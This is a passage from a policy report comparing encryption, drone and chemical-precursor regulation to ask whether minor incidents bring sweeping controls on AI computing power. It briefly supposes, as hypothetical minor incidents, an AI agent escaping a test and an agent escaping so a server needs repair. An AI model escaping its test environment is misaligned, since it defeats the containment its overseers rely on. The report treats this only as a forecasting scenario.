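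On September 13, 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for a worldwide ban on encryption products without back doors. He also wanted a new body, appointed by the Supreme Court, to decide when the government could use the back doors. By October 16, his spokesman was telling reporters that there was "no intention" of introducing a bill (McCullagh 2001). The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, welcomed the reversal and said it had already written to Gregg opposing the idea (CCIA 2001).

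Congress was willing to act that autumn. Ten days after Gregg gave up, President Bush signed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance. In Kingdon's terms, a policy window was open, but a ban on strong encryption was a poor candidate for it. The government had freed encryption exports less than two years earlier, after a long argument that left opponents of controls organized and well prepared. Legislators who wanted to look tough on terrorism could also vote for other measures.

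After the San Bernardino shooting, the FBI recovered an iPhone used by one of the attackers, Syed Farook, but could not get past the passcode. In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple, under a 1789 law, to write software that would remove the phone's limits on guessing the passcode. Apple refused. The dispute made encryption "a topic for dinner table discussion", according to Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy*. But the FBI's demand for access predated the shooting. Its director, James Comey, had been asking Congress for guaranteed access since Apple and Google announced default encryption on phones in September 2014.

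The case ended in late March 2016, when the FBI said an outside party had helped it open the phone. This weakened the argument for a new law, because investigators had managed without one. Senators Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein, who led the Senate Intelligence Committee, released a draft bill two weeks later anyway. It would have required companies that received a court order to hand over data in readable form or help the authorities make it readable. In effect, it would have banned companies from offering encryption they could not undo. The Obama administration did not back the draft, which soon lost momentum. R Street's *What are the Crypto Wars?* (2021) recounts that another bill, the Lawful Access to Encrypted Data Act of June 2020, led some people to declare that the encryption wars were back. Congress did not pass that bill either.

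Australia's government announced in July 2017 that it would make technology companies help investigators with encrypted messages, and it introduced the Assistance and Access Bill in September 2018. A parliamentary committee was still examining the bill when a man stabbed three people in central Melbourne on November 9, killing one. Ministers cited the attack and the risk of more violence over Christmas, and pressed the committee to finish early. The Labor opposition had wanted amendments but let the bill pass on December 6, the last sitting day of the year.

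Under the Act, agencies can order a company to give help it can already give, or to build a new capability. They cannot order it to create a "systemic weakness", a term that critics found dangerously vague. Of the cases here, this is the clearest one in which an event affected the timing of a law, probably by some months. But the government already had the text ready, and the opposition largely cooperated. The law works through orders to particular companies and did not ban strong encryption.

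### Britain's order to Apple

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the British government could already give a company a "technical capability notice", a secret order to maintain the ability to help investigators. According to press reports, Apple received one in January 2025. It concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the keys to most iCloud data only on the user's own devices, so Apple cannot read the data even with a warrant. In February Apple withdrew the feature from Britain. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) does not connect the notice to any particular incident, though any incident that prompted it may also be secret.

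The strongest resistance came from the US government. Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced in August 2025 that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. In October the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a new order in September, and Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* says this order reportedly covered only "British users". Apple's first legal challenge ended that month because circumstances had changed, and the company brought another in July 2026.

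On November 19, 2026, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court for certain national security cases, confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. The judgment by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) dealt with secrecy, and the tribunal expects to consider in the first half of 2027 whether the notice is lawful. Two days after the judgment, new users in Britain still could not turn the feature on, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). Apple had told existing users that they would eventually have to turn it off, but had set no deadline.

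The British case shows that a government with broad legal power may have little need for a public event before it acts. A minister could issue a secret order, and it took almost two years for a court to confirm that the order existed. Anyone forecasting controls on computing power should therefore consider what officials can do under existing law as well as what legislators might pass after an incident. But the order affected only one company's storage service, and people in Britain can still use other products with strong encryption.

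### Do the same obstacles protect AI chips?

Common explanations for the American failures are that opponents were well organized, the security agencies were divided, and strong encryption had already spread too widely to control.

Organized opposition to the encryption controls is well documented. Kehl and colleagues describe a coalition of companies, privacy advocates and technical experts from across the political spectrum, which fought first Clipper and then the export rules. AI companies have at least as much money and an equally strong reason to resist a cap on their training runs, but they may find it harder to build such a broad coalition. Very few people own a cluster of AI chips, whereas anyone with a phone has private messages to protect. Some people who worry about technology and civil liberties would also welcome limits on AI companies. The industry is less united too, since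 OpenAI and Anthropic have both discussed common limits on their most capable models.

Divisions among the security agencies are a weaker explanation. Crowell, a former NSA deputy director, opposed Gregg's plan in a news story reposted by HITB, but by then he ran a company that sold security software. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, also disagreed with the FBI about back doors in 2016. Both were retired officials, and Kehl and colleagues report that the NSA itself supported the calls for access in 2014 and 2015, so the agencies were more united than this explanation suggests. They could be more divided over AI chips, because military and intelligence agencies want powerful AI systems themselves and fear that rivals will build them first. A cap could exempt government projects, as the encryption rules exempted banks, but the agencies also rely on commercial developers.

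The spread of encryption probably mattered most, but it is the explanation that applies least well to computing power. Anyone can copy an encryption program for free, and by the 1990s people could get strong ones from abroad. A US ban would have restricted law-abiding Americans while leaving criminals with plenty of alternatives. Nobody can copy a chip that way, so restricting advanced chips would leave developers with few substitutes for large-scale training, at least for some years. The same argument does apply to finished AI models that anyone can download, because they can be copied as easily as encryption programs.

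Clipper's cost problem also largely disappears with AI chips. Buyers had to pay for Clipper hardware when free software would do, but AI developers already buy expensive chips because they have no good alternative. A tracking or licensing feature would add only a little to the price, but the technical problem remains. Clipper's designers protected the chip's secrets against tampering, and Blaze got around the escrow system through the chip's normal interface. The owner of an AI cluster would have a stronger motive than Blaze to find a similar workaround, and far more money to spend on it.

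Police also needed back doors less than they had feared. Blaze cites the official US wiretap report for 2010, in which investigators met encryption in six of 3,194 cases and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. They could often find the unencrypted text or the key on a suspect's computer. Encryption on phones later gave them more trouble, as the San Bernardino case shows. Sweeping controls on computing power could likewise prove less necessary after a minor AI incident if the developer fixes the fault or better monitoring catches the next one. The comparison would be less reassuring if the same kind of failure kept returning in more capable models.

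A law passed after an incident could easily require a new control feature in future AI chips, but not in those already sold. If total computing power doubled every year and nobody retired a chip, hardware without the feature would make up half the total after one year and a quarter after two. If a law had required a new feature in encryption programs, people could have kept using the old programs indefinitely and made as many free copies as they liked.

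## Did incidents bring broad controls on drones?

Drones offer the strongest support for the prediction that minor incidents lead to sweeping controls. After a run of incidents that killed nobody, the United States made nearly every drone owner register, and after a mysterious airport closure Britain greatly enlarged the no-fly zones around its runways. But these rules placed little burden on most owners, and officials had already been working on much of their content. The harshest measure, an American block on new foreign-made models, stemmed more from rivalry with China and worries about supply than from any incident.

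### A crash at the White House

At around 3 a.m. on January 26, 2015, a man in Washington lost control of a small drone he was flying outside his apartment window. It climbed to about 100 feet and headed west, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney's Office Will Not Pursue Charges Against Man Whose Errant Drone*. The man went to bed not knowing where it had gone. When he woke to news that it had crashed on the White House grounds, he contacted the Secret Service. PBS reported that police had locked down the perimeter for about two hours.

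The crash hurt nobody, but President Obama was calling for drone regulation by the next day, as Geier reported in *Obama calls for drone regulation after White House crash* (2015). DJI, the Chinese company that had made the drone, announced within days a software update to keep its Phantom models from flying in central Washington. (It removed such automatic barriers across the United States in January 2025 and now mostly warns pilots instead.)

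Four weeks after the crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, published a major proposal on small commercial drones. The FAA would have found it very hard to write the proposal in four weeks, and Congress had asked for a plan to bring drones into the airspace back in 2012. The proposal also loosened the rules. Before the crash, companies already needed the FAA's authorization to fly drones at all, which was the tightest American control on drone flights. The proposal, which the FAA made final in 2016, about a year and a half after the crash, let them fly under standard conditions instead.

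### Registration for hobbyists

Hobbyists faced few rules until reports of dangerous flying multiplied. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Registration and Marking Requirements for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2015) counts 238 reports of potentially unsafe drone flights in 2014 and 1,133 in the first eleven months of 2015. The FAA estimated that people flew about 200,000 hobby drones in 2014 and bought about 800,000 more in the first nine months of 2015, so the reports grew roughly in line with the number of drones. Many of the reports described nothing close to a collision. The Academy of Model Aeronautics, a hobbyists' association, reviewed 764 reports that year and found only 27 that explicitly described a near miss.

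On October 19, 2015, the government announced that owners would have to register hobby drones like other aircraft. A task force of manufacturers, retailers, police and aviation groups reported a month later, and the rule took effect on December 21, nine weeks after the announcement. It covered drones flown outdoors weighing more than 0.55 pounds (250 grams) and less than 55 pounds. An owner had to be at least 13, give a name and address, pay $5 every three years and mark the drone with a registration number. One fee covered all of a hobbyist's drones. The maximum penalty for not registering was three years in prison.

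An agency normally publishes a proposed rule and takes comments before making it binding. The Federal Aviation Administration skipped this step because it expected about 800,000 new drones to enter use in the last quarter of the year, many of them flown by people who knew nothing about airspace. It listed seven incidents as examples, including the White House crash. In June a drone had grounded firefighting aircraft at a California wildfire for two and a half hours, and in September debris from a falling drone had cut and bruised a baby in a stroller.

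The incidents can explain only why the rule was extended to hobbyists and why it came so quickly, because the February proposal had already dealt with registration for commercial drones. The White House crash probably contributed little, since almost nine months passed between it and the October announcement. The steady rise in reports and the approach of Christmas probably mattered more. The rule seems to have resulted from accumulated pressure, with no single incident being enough to cause it.

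### A court strikes the rule down, and Congress restores it

In 2012 Congress had told the FAA that it "may not promulgate any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft". John Taylor, a hobbyist, argued his own case against the registration rule, and in May 2017 a federal appeals court agreed with him. The FAA argued that the law had always required aircraft to be registered and that the agency had only stopped exempting hobbyists. Kavanaugh (2017), in *Taylor v. Huerta*, rejected this argument because the rule created a new process, fees and penalties for people who had never had to deal with the agency. He added that Congress could change the law.

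Kelley Drye's *That Won’t Fly* reports that about 760,000 hobbyists had registered under the rule, and the FAA offered them their $5 back. Seven months later, Congress restored the rule in the annual defense act, as Roberson (2017) explains in *New Drone Provisions Enacted Through National Defense Legislation*. The Small UAV Coalition, an industry group, thanked Congress for restoring it, according to Unmanned Aerial's *Hobbyist Drone Registration Officially Back*.

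The drone industry supported a register, whereas companies fought controls on encryption for years. Drone companies wanted permission to do more, such as make deliveries, and regulators could grant this more easily if a register helped police find reckless flyers. AI companies might accept a reporting rule for similar reasons, but they would have much less reason to accept a cap on their training runs.

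### Gatwick

On the evening of December 19, 2018, staff at Gatwick, Britain's second-busiest airport, reported drones over the airfield. Each time the airport prepared to reopen, someone reported another drone. The closure lasted 30 hours and disrupted 1,000 flights and more than 140,000 passengers, according to *Gatwick drone inquiry has ‘no lines of inquiry’ left to pursue* (Thompson, 2019). The airline easyJet alone put its costs at about £15 million. The incident counts as minor because nobody was hurt and flights soon resumed, but it is near the upper limit of what "minor" can cover.

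There may not have been a drone, as a senior Sussex detective said publicly a few days later. The government then blamed poor communication. By September 2019 the police had concluded that there were at least two drones. Thompson reports that they relied on 129 sightings, 109 of them by credible witnesses such as airport staff, police officers and a pilot. But the police never identified a culprit, and no confirmed photograph or video of the drones has become public. In *Ian Hudson v The Information Commissioner* (2024), the First-tier Tribunal overturned a ruling that had let the police avoid answering a question about the sightings.

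Doubt about what had been in the sky did not change the rules that followed, because ministers had to respond to a closed airport and stranded families either way. An AI incident could likewise affect policy even if engineers later decided that the first reports were wrong.

### Which British rules came first

Most of the British rules that people associate with Gatwick were law before the incident there. An order of May 2018 banned drones from flying above 400 feet, or within 1 km of an airport's boundary, without permission. It also required operators of drones weighing 250 grams or more to register, and their pilots to pass an online test, from November 2019.

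The larger no-fly zone came after Gatwick, but the government had considered one earlier. The Department for Transport's *Taking Flight*, a consultation paper of July 2018, asked the public whether 1 km was enough and said the government had considered zones of up to 5 km. Airports and airlines replied that 1 km was too small. The Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Air Navigation (Amendment) Order 2019* (2019) gives their reasoning, which can be checked from an airliner's angle of descent. An airliner normally approaches at about three degrees, so it is below 400 feet for roughly the last 2.3 km before touchdown. A drone could therefore fly legally outside the 1 km zone and still be in the airliner's path.

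The government announced the larger zone on January 7, 2019, less than three weeks after Gatwick reopened, and it took effect on March 13. At most large airports it is a circle with a radius of about 4.6 km, plus a strip 1 km wide extending 5 km from each end of the runway. Drones of any weight need permission to fly there. The BMFA told British model flyers in a notice, *DfT Publishes Amendments to the Air Navigation Order*, that the department "expedited" the change because of Gatwick and a similar scare at Heathrow in January.

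So Gatwick brought in the larger zone sooner, and perhaps made it larger than it would have been. But the zone did little about the problem Gatwick had exposed. Flying a drone over the runway was already illegal, and anyone who endangered an aircraft faced up to five years in prison. The government conceded in the Department for Transport's *Taking Flight* (2019) that a larger zone "would not prevent a deliberate incident". It chose the zone because airlines had asked for one and officials had studied it, which is what Kingdon would expect when a policy window opens. New police powers against drone misuse, which ministers had also been planning before Gatwick, needed an act of Parliament and did not become law until April 2021.

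### Remote identification and the New Jersey sightings

A drone register is of little use when people on the ground can't read the number on a drone 300 feet up. The FAA's remote identification rule, published in January 2021, therefore requires drones to broadcast an identification number, their position and altitude, and the location of the controller or takeoff point. People nearby can receive the signal on a phone, and police can match the number to an owner. Owners of older drones can attach a separate transmitter or fly at approved sites.

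No single incident explains the FAA's remote identification rule for drones. Congress told the FAA to develop the standards in July 2016, and the agency began enforcing the rule only in March 2024. In between, it received about 53,000 comments on its proposal and dropped a requirement that drones also send their data over the internet.

Eight months after enforcement of remote identification began, people in New Jersey started reporting mysterious drones at night, some of them near a military base. The FBI had received more than 5,000 tips by mid-December 2024, of which about 100 seemed worth following up. Federal agencies concluded that people had seen lawful drones, ordinary planes, helicopters and stars. Remote identification could not settle for the public what the objects were, partly because planes and stars don't send drone signals.

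The government responded narrowly to the month of national alarm and did not restrict drones in general. The FAA banned drone flights over 22 places in New Jersey for about a month, and later added sites in New York. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer tried to rush through a bill giving state and local authorities more power to detect and stop drones, but Rand Paul blocked it. In June 2025, President Trump signed orders that sought both better protection against drones and easier rules for commercial flights. Congress gave local police powers like those in the bill a year after Schumer's attempt, when the approaching World Cup had strengthened the case.

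### The block on foreign-made drones

On December 22, 2025, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, went much further and added nearly all foreign-made drones and their critical components to its Covered List of equipment it considers a security risk. Drones contain radios, so new models need FCC approval to be sold in the United States, and the listing keeps new foreign models off the market. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the listing applies even to drones that American companies make abroad.

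Owners can keep flying the drones they have, and shops can still sell models that the FCC approved earlier. But the FCC could also ban further imports and sales of those models under a procedure it adopted in October 2025 (Holland & Knight, 2025). The Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security can exempt a product, and in January 2026 the FCC exempted some models for a year, including those on a Pentagon-approved list.

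Congress had already singled out China's two best-known drone makers, DJI and Autel. The defense act it passed in December 2024 required the FCC to list their equipment unless a security agency cleared them within a year. The act passed in the same month as the New Jersey scare, but efforts to restrict DJI had begun earlier. In 2017 the US Army told its units to stop using DJI drones, and in September 2024, two months before the first New Jersey sightings, the House passed a bill against the company. Security officials worried mainly that Chinese companies could pass data to their government.

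Concern about China does not fully explain the rule, which also blocks drones made in France. Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, notes that the security finding behind the listing treats all foreign products alike and never mentions "foreign adversaries". According to the finding, American manufacturers cannot depend on foreign parts if they are to meet wartime demand. Converge Digest's *FCC Bans Foreign-Made Drones and Critical Components* reports that the finding also cites surveillance, data theft and possible future attacks on the 2026 World Cup and 2028 Olympics. Past incidents may have made officials more receptive to such warnings, but rivalry with China and the wish for a domestic industry explain the rule's timing and design much better. That rivalry also shaped the export controls on AI chips.

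### Does covering everyone make a rule sweeping?

| Rule | Who it covers | Burden | Prepared before the event? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US registration, 2015 | Nearly all drones over 250 g | Light | For commercial drones |
| British height limit, 1 km zone, registration and test, 2018 | Nearly all drones | Light | Already law before Gatwick |
| Larger British airport zone, 2019 | Drones near protected airfields | Heavy there, none elsewhere | Under consultation |
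| US remote identification, 2021 | Drones that need registration | Moderate | No single event |
| New Jersey flight bans, 2024 | Drones over 22 places | Heavy, for a month | Apparently not |
| US block on foreign-made drones, 2025 | Nearly all new foreign models | Heavy for makers, light for current owners | No single event |

Registration is the broadest rule that incidents helped to produce. It isn't sweeping in this report's sense, because registered owners could fly almost exactly as before. The AI equivalent would be requiring developers to report large training runs. A sweeping drone rule would have stopped most people from flying or made them ask permission for each flight, and neither country imposed one after an incident. The block on foreign drone models comes closest to a sweeping rule in its effect on hardware, but it favors domestic manufacturers, whereas a sweeping compute control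 would have to restrict domestic developers.

The FAA also had legal authority that an AI regulator would lack. It already had power over anything that flies, and an existing law required aircraft to be registered, so it could act in nine weeks without asking Congress, although the court later decided that it had gone too far. No American agency has a similar general power over training runs. A president could try to stretch other laws, as the 2023 reporting rule did with the Defense Production Act, but a cap would stretch them much further than a reporting duty.

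Registration also let police identify the owner of a crashed drone, which they often couldn't do before. Frontier AI hardly has this problem, because the few companies that train the largest models are already well known. A register of them would add little and would be a less convincing answer to public alarm. After an AI incident, legislators might instead require testing or incident reports, which would not restrict hardware.

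The best argument for taking light rules seriously is that they can make stricter ones practical. Drone registration did this for remote identification, which followed about five years afterward. Remote identification applies to the drones that need registration, and police use the register to look up the owner. A duty to report large training runs could similarly help a government that later wanted to license them, since it would already know who was running them, where, and on how many chips.

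## Did incidents bring broad controls on chemical precursors?

A precursor is a chemical that people can turn into an explosive or an illegal drug. Governments restrict many precursors because they are unlikely to find every bomb or drug laboratory, and the case for controlling AI chips is similar. Historically, worse events did not reliably bring stronger controls. In 1995 a fertilizer bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City, and thirty years later the United States still had no final federal rule on who could buy that fertilizer. But in August 2006 British police broke up a plot against airliners before it hurt anyone, and within hours the authorities changed what passengers could carry on board.

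### Why regulate the ingredients?

A homemade bomb may exist for only a few days in a place known only to the bomber, but its ingredients come from factories and shops that a government can license and inspect. Restricting those ingredients also inconveniences people who mean no harm, since the Government of Ireland's *Explosives precursors* notes that the vast majority of chemicals have legitimate uses. Regulators therefore usually keep the product on sale but limit the strength or amount that the public can buy, or make sellers check their customers and report suspicious orders.

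The argument for regulating compute has the same form, with finished AI models in place of bombs and chips in place of ingredients. Chips should be easier to regulate than fertilizer because they have far fewer sellers.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to buyers. Precursor rules are meant to distinguish a farmer from a bomber posing as one, but a serious AI accident could easily come from a company that bought its chips openly for a lawful business. Under a rule modeled on precursor law, that company would pass an identity check and be allowed to buy, so the rule would not be a sweeping control. To restrict the leading developers, a government would have to limit how much legitimate professionals can buy, which precursor laws seldom do.

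### Oklahoma City and an unfinished rule

Ammonium nitrate is mainly a fertilizer, but mining and construction companies also use it in explosives. It was the main explosive in the Oklahoma City bombing, according to *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program* from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which handles chemical security for the Department of Homeland Security. The bombing easily meets Birkland's definition of a focusing event. Yet the antiterrorism act Congress passed a year later only ordered a study of controls on explosive ingredients.

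In December 2007, more than twelve years after the Oklahoma City bombing, Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to regulate sales of ammonium nitrate. According to MPR News' *U.S. wants ammonium nitrate regulations to fight terrorists* (2011), the department missed its 2008 deadline for a final rule and asked for comments instead. One concern was that some farmers lacked the computer or the computer skills to file the required reports.

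In August 2011, DHS published a proposed rule, *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program* (2011), that would require buyers and sellers to register so that the government could check their names against its terrorist watchlist. Sellers would have to refuse anyone without a registration number and photo ID, keep records of each sale for two years, and report thefts. The Fertilizer Institute, which represents producers and retailers, objected to the paperwork, according to Chemical Processing's *The Fertilizer Institute Comments on the Ammonium Nitrate Security Program* (2011).

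Two further disasters did not speed up the rule. Anders Breivik had set off a fertilizer bomb in Oslo twelve days before the department published its proposal. In April 2013, a fire at a fertilizer depot in West, Texas, detonated a store of ammonium nitrate and killed 15 people. The department kept studying the problem and in 2019 invited comments on a technical report from a national laboratory. The government's regulatory agenda for August 2024 still listed the program as a proposed rule. By September 2025, the Federal Register's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2025) listed it instead under "long-term actions", a category for rules on which agencies expect no action within a year.

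Congress did pass a law on ammonium nitrate, but it required a department to write a rule, and buyers had no duties under the law until that rule was written. The delay was probably due in part to the burden the rule would have placed on farmers and dealers at every sale, while its benefit was a smaller chance of an attack that might never come. The same could happen after an AI incident. If Congress ordered the Commerce Department to write limits on training runs, the press would probably report a crackdown, but developers could keep training without those limits for years while officials held hearings and commissioned studies.

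### A program that ended when its authority ran out

The Department of Homeland Security had more success with chemical plants, for a while. In 2007 it set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, under authority Congress had given it in a spending act the previous year. Officials had worried about an attack on an American chemical plant since September 11, but no such attack had prompted the program. It aimed to secure the places that held any of more than 300 dangerous chemicals. It did not control sales, as Occupational Health & Safety's *DHS Setting Up Ammonium Nitrate Regulatory Program* (2008) points out.

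By 2023 the government had classed about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities as high-risk, according to *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Owners of high-risk facilities had to write security plans that met 18 standards, admit inspectors and have staff vetted for links to terrorism. The vetting cost the government about $500,000 a year and had covered roughly 500,000 people by the time it ended.

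The program's authority was temporary, and Congress had extended it four times, usually with little fuss. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 for another two years. Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) describes how the bill then stalled in the Senate, where Rand Paul objected that the program burdened businesses, kept new companies out of the industry and duplicated other rules. An earlier GAO review gave this argument some support. It found some duplicative requirements in six of eight other federal programs, but also gaps. The week the authority expired, Paul predicted that "nobody will notice" when the program ended, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*.

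The difficulty of passing legislation usually protects existing rules, but because this program had an expiry date, its supporters had to win at every stage to keep it. A compute control that Congress passed in a hurry might well have an expiry date too, since making a measure temporary is an easy way to win over doubtful legislators. The control could then lapse even if most of Congress still supported it.

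Three years later, the program had not returned. Owners of high-risk plants now decide for themselves how much security they need. CISA offers voluntary help, but its active staff for chemical security fell from 214 in fiscal year 2024 to 52 in 2025, and it has cut back on site visits. Companies cannot check employees against the terrorist watchlist because only the government can access it. GAO recommended that CISA develop a voluntary way to have employees checked, but CISA did not agree. CISA also told GAO that it had not assessed how ending the program affected security, so Paul's prediction remains largely untested.

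### Europe's two regulations

The European Union was also slow, but it did adopt controls. Its governments made explosives precursors a priority in 2008, after the bombings in Madrid in 2004 and London in 2005. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2018)209* (2018) dates the proposal to September 2010 and the regulation to January 2013. The regulation barred members of the public from buying or possessing certain chemicals above set concentrations, although each country could allow it through licenses or, in some cases, by registering sales. Businesses that needed the chemicals for their work could still buy them.

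Jan Mulder, who steered the bill on explosives precursors through the European Parliament, told colleagues that the proposal had come well before Breivik's Oslo bomb, according to the debate record in European Parliament's *Κυκλοφορία στην αγορά και χρήση πρόδρομων ουσιών εκρηκτικών υλών* (2012). UPI (2012) reported the vote alongside the bomb, which killed eight people and injured at least 209, so a reader could easily conclude that the attack had led to the law. Ana Gomes, a Portuguese member, said she would have expected the attack to make national governments take the matter more seriously, but complained that bureaucratic turf disputes and business interests had held the law up. Parliament approved the bill by 595 to 12 sixteen months after the bombing, and the restrictions applied only from September 2014.

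Another member, Andrew Brons, warned in the same debate that would-be bombers could stockpile chemicals while legislators deliberated. This problem would be worse with computing power. A developer that expected a cap could order chips early or start its largest training run before the cap took effect, and unlike a bomber's chemicals, the chips could be reused for years.

Terrorists kept using homemade explosives, including in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016 and Manchester in 2017. The Commission found that criminals had looked for chemicals online or in countries with looser rules, and that registering sales did not deter them. It claimed that the "vast majority" of terrorist attacks in the EU had involved homemade explosives, but the European Parliament's *Tackling terrorism* puts the share at about 40% of attacks between 2015 and 2017.

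The replacement, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), ended licenses for four chemicals that the public had no legitimate reason to buy at high concentrations. It also extended to online marketplaces the duty to report suspicious sales. Parliament passed it by 616 votes to 7, according to Parltrack's *2018/0103(COD) Marketing and use of explosives precursors*. It applied from February 2021, more than five years after the Paris attacks.

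Attacks probably influenced the 2019 regulation more than the 2013 one. After the Paris and Brussels attacks, the Commission said that existing controls needed strengthening. In October 2017, a month after a bomb on a London train at Parsons Green, it urged governments to use their existing powers. The 2013 regulation also contributed, by providing a legal framework to tighten and several years of evidence about loopholes, much as drone registration prepared the way for remote identification.

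Both regulations are broad in the sense that they cover the general public across the EU. But they mainly burden hobbyists and shopkeepers, and professional users can still get what they need. An equivalent rule for AI would stop private individuals from renting large clusters but leave OpenAI and Google free to train whatever they wanted.

### Cold medicine and a gradual problem

American controls on methamphetamine ingredients developed gradually rather than in response to a single event. From 1988 onward, Congress repeatedly tightened controls on the chemicals that illegal drug makers used, but for years it left ordinary cold medicines mostly alone. Small home laboratories then spread through much of the rural United States, where they caused fires, contaminated houses and endangered children. In 2004, a few months after a methamphetamine maker killed a state trooper, Oklahoma put tablets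 containing the decongestant pseudoephedrine behind pharmacy counters. Many other states copied the rule.

Congress then passed the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005, which President Bush signed in March 2006 as part of the renewal of the Patriot Act. The act required shops to keep the medicines behind a counter or in a locked cabinet, ask buyers for photo ID and record each sale. It limited each customer to 3.6 grams of the active ingredient in a day and 9 grams in 30 days.

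The act also extended national quotas to the manufacture and import of these ingredients, the closest parallel here to a cap on computing power. Quotas restrict legitimate companies as well as criminals, but these were politically possible partly because the drug industry could still get what it needed for ordinary medicine. A quota above legitimate demand has little effect on an honest company. A cap on AI training low enough to matter would be harder to pass because it would target the largest legitimate users.

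Police found far fewer home laboratories in the next few years. The number then partly recovered as drug makers recruited groups of people who each bought a legal amount, and traffickers in Mexico supplied much of the market by other routes. If a rule counted each cloud customer's computing power separately, an AI developer could similarly try to stay under the limit by renting through several companies, though it would also have to split the training run.

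Lists of controlled precursors also go out of date. In 2026 the EU added nine chemicals to its drug-precursor controls, according to its drugs agency (EUDA, 2026). By November, members of the European Parliament were backing a further law, aimed partly at "designer precursors" that drug makers use to get around existing lists (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade*, 2026). Rules that define restricted AI chips by their technical features need similar updating.

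Legislators attached the methamphetamine act to a bill that Congress was likely to pass anyway. They did the same with several of the laws above, putting the ammonium nitrate mandate and the authority for the chemical plant program into spending acts and restoring drone registration in a defense act. In the United States, the passage of a large bill may therefore open a policy window more reliably than an incident does. An AI incident a few weeks before Congress passes the annual defense bill could have more effect than a worse one just afterward.

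### The airliner plot of August 2006

On the night of August 9, 2006, British police began arresting about two dozen people over a suspected plot to blow up airliners bound for North America with liquid explosives hidden in drink bottles. By the next morning, passengers leaving Britain could take little more than travel documents and a few essentials into the cabin. The United States banned nearly all liquids from hand luggage the same day.

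Officials soon replaced the emergency bans with a rule that airports could sustain. In late September the United States began allowing small containers in a clear plastic bag. The EU limited containers to 100 milliliters from November 6, less than three months after the arrests. In December the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, recommended similar limits to its members, and much of the world adopted them.

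The plot counts as a minor incident under this report's definition because it killed nobody and destroyed nothing, and it is the best evidence so far that a harmless event can bring a very broad rule. Unlike most AI incidents, though, it involved people trying to kill large numbers of others, and after September 11 nobody needed persuading that terrorists could do so with aircraft. When an AI agent escapes a test and does no damage, there is much more room to argue about what would have happened next.

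An earlier warning about liquids came in December 1994, when a terrorist planted a small liquid bomb on a Philippine airliner as a trial for a larger plot against flights to the United States. The bomb killed one passenger, but no lasting worldwide limit on liquids followed. The public had not yet seen an attack on the scale of September 11, and the United States had no federal agency dedicated to transport security until Congress created the Transportation Security Administration in November 2001.

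That agency could order new screening at once, without the usual notice and comment period. British ministers could already give security instructions to airports and airlines. The European Commission could change the EU's detailed screening rules without a new law if a committee of national experts approved. Security officers were already searching bags at every major airport. Some officials had also followed the investigation before the arrests, which gave them a little time to prepare.

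As at Gatwick, officials acted before the facts were settled. In 2008 a jury convicted three of the men of conspiracy to murder but could not agree on whether they had meant to attack aircraft. A second jury convicted them of plotting to do so in September 2009, almost three years after the EU limit took effect.

### Who paid for each rule?

| Case | Harm behind it | Delay | Breadth | Who bore the cost | Did it last? |
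|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ammonium nitrate rule | 168 deaths in 1995 | Over 12 years to a law; no final rule after 30 | All buyers and sellers, if completed | Farmers and dealers | Never took effect |
| US chemical plant program | No attack on a US plant | No single event | About 7% of facilities | Plant owners | Lapsed in 2023 |
| EU regulation, 2013 | Mass-casualty attacks from 2004 | Almost 9 years | General public | Hobbyists and shops | Replaced by a stricter one |
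| EU regulation, 2019 | Further attacks from 2015 | Over 3 years to pass, 5 to apply | General public, with fewer exceptions | Hobbyists, shops and online sellers | Yes |
| US methamphetamine law | Gradual spread of drug laboratories | No single event | Retail buyers, plus national quotas | Shoppers, pharmacies and drug companies | Yes |
| Airline liquids limit | None | Hours; under 3 months for the EU limit | Air passengers in much of the world | Passengers and airports | Yes, with recent exceptions |

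The fastest rule, the limit on liquids in carry-on bags, followed the least harmful event, but the lack of harm can hardly have made it fast. Better explanations are that officials already had the power to impose it and that the burden was spread across many passengers. If the limit delays each of a billion passengers by one minute, they lose about 1,900 years in total, but no passenger loses enough to justify hiring a lobbyist. Airlines also had reason to cooperate, because frightened customers buy fewer tickets.

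The direct costs of a sweeping compute control would fall mainly on a few very large companies, each of which could afford to fight it for years. The industry might still accept limits if customers and investors became frightened enough, as airlines accepted the limit on liquids, but that would probably take something more alarming than an incident in which an agent escapes and a server has to be repaired. American officials can already require licenses for chip exports but have no clear power over domestic training runs, so a fast response to an AI incident would also be easier to aim at foreign buyers than at American developers.

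The liquids limit lasted partly because nobody had to vote to renew it. Airports also needed years to install scanners that could check larger containers. The 100-milliliter limit was still common in 2025, when some British airports with the new scanners began to drop it. Officials who relaxed it sooner would have risked blame for any later attack, and passengers had grown used to the plastic bags. An emergency compute control without an expiry date might persist for similar reasons, especially if the regulator had to certify that a larger training run was safe before allowing it.

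## Why do some expect a small accident to be enough, and others expect a disaster to change nothing?

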